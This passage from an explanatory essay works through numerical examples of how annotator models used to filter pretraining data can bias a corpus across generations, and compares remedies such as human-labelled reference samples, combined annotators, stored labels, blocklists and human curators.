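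Falahati and colleagues also tested the theory with GPT-2 (a small model from 2019), using preferences about the length of its answers. When the owner and the public preferred different lengths, the answers settled at around four words. But the paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and the result fits the theorem only if the second range is correct.

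### Testing the remedies

Keeping the raw corpus is the most useful single precaution because it prevents the compounding in the first column, but it doesn't recover the 3.3 points lost in one filtering or stop the annotator from shifting. Developers also want recent text, and new crawls contain text written by earlier models. If 30% of a new crawl came from models that were trained on the 16.7% mix and reproduced that share, the view would appear in 19% of the crawl's texts before filtering and 15.8% after. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) studies loops of this kind in which developers add real data back at every step.

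A fixed human-labelled sample can reveal both the original bias and a later shift. Suppose people label 1,000 sincere texts from the raw corpus, of which 200 express the view. The annotator would keep about 152 of the 200 (76%) and 760 of the other 800 (95%). The ratio of these rates is 0.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.86, so the bias would be obvious. Running the next annotator on the same texts would probably reveal a fall in the ratio to 0.67.

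The sample works much less well for rare views. If 1% of the texts express a view, 1,000 texts contain about ten examples. If the annotator keeps seven or eight of them, the developer can't tell whether it dropped the others by chance or because of a bias. She can search for more examples, but only of views she has thought to look for. She also has to keep the sample out of the training data. Nor can the sample reveal a bias that the people who labelled it share.

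Using annotators of different origin helps if their errors differ and the developer combines their judgments sensibly. Suppose two annotators each discard 24% of sincere texts with the view and 5% of the others, and make their mistakes independently. If the developer keeps a text when either annotator accepts it, the view's share of the kept texts is 19.1%. If she requires both to accept it, the share falls to 13.8%, which is worse than using one annotator. If the two always make the same mistakes, both rules give 16.7%, the same as one annotator.

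The more generous rule lets through more of what she wanted to remove. If two annotators each catch 90% of satire, and their errors are again independent, the rule rejects only 81% of it. The number of companies isn't a good guide to independence either. Christian and colleagues found that Qwen-based reward models lean towards communion even more than Gemma-based ones do, so pairing Qwen with Gemma would not balance that preference. The developer needs to measure each annotator's errors before combining the annotators.

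Storing labels instead of deleting text makes a bad selection reversible. If the text was deleted and the developer later learns that the ratio was 0.8, she can give the remaining texts that express the view a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, which restores their share to 20%. But reweighting can't recover the kinds of text that were lost. If the annotator mainly discarded dry or humorous defences of the view, she would be repeating the solemn ones. If she kept the full text, she can relabel it with a better annotator.

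Myntti and colleagues could run their register experiments because HPLT had stored register scores. They chose the less thoroughly cleaned version of the corpus because cleaning might remove more of some registers than others. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts and recommend recording the date, the threshold and, where possible, the tool's version.

Stored labels don't help a successor that trains only on the texts labelled sincere, because the view's share of its data is still 16.7%. The developer could instead keep more of the corpus and tell the model what kind of text each one is. Tice and colleagues similarly suggest adding context to much of the natural discussion of misbehaving AI and removing only especially harmful material. A note that a column is satire might let a successor learn from it without taking it at face value. Testing this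 would mean comparing models trained with and without such notes.

### Human curators and simple filters

The alternatives to selection by models also have biases, so all of this could make selection by models look worse than it is. Myntti and colleagues cite evidence that filtering by web address biases a corpus, and that the collections developers use as examples of good text can favour certain topics, languages or groups of people. The *Alignment Pretraining* blocklist removed a huge variety of text because it contained certain words. Perspective learned from human ratings and was not a prompted language model, so some of its bias may have come from people.

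An annotator model can use context that a blocklist ignores, so it may start with a smaller bias. Suppose a blocklist keeps texts with the view at 0.8 times the rate of others, while an annotator model starts at 0.95 times, but its rate shifts strongly with its training data. Both filter the raw corpus in every generation. After five generations, the view's share is 16.7% with the blocklist and 17.3% with the annotator. The share with the annotator doesn't drop below the share with the blocklist until the ninth generation.

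Anyone can read a blocklist, and its rules stay the same until somebody edits them. Human curators are less consistent, but a varied group of them may have biases that partly cancel, whereas a single annotator model applies the same bias to billions of documents. Curators' judgments may also shift as they read more text that models wrote or selected, though probably more slowly than those of a model trained directly on the filtered corpus.

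A developer can compare all three methods by running them on the same human-labelled sample and calculating how often each keeps sincere texts that express a given view, compared with other sincere texts. Once the sample exists, testing the blocklist and the annotator model takes almost no extra work, but testing the curators requires a second group of people who have not seen the reference labels.
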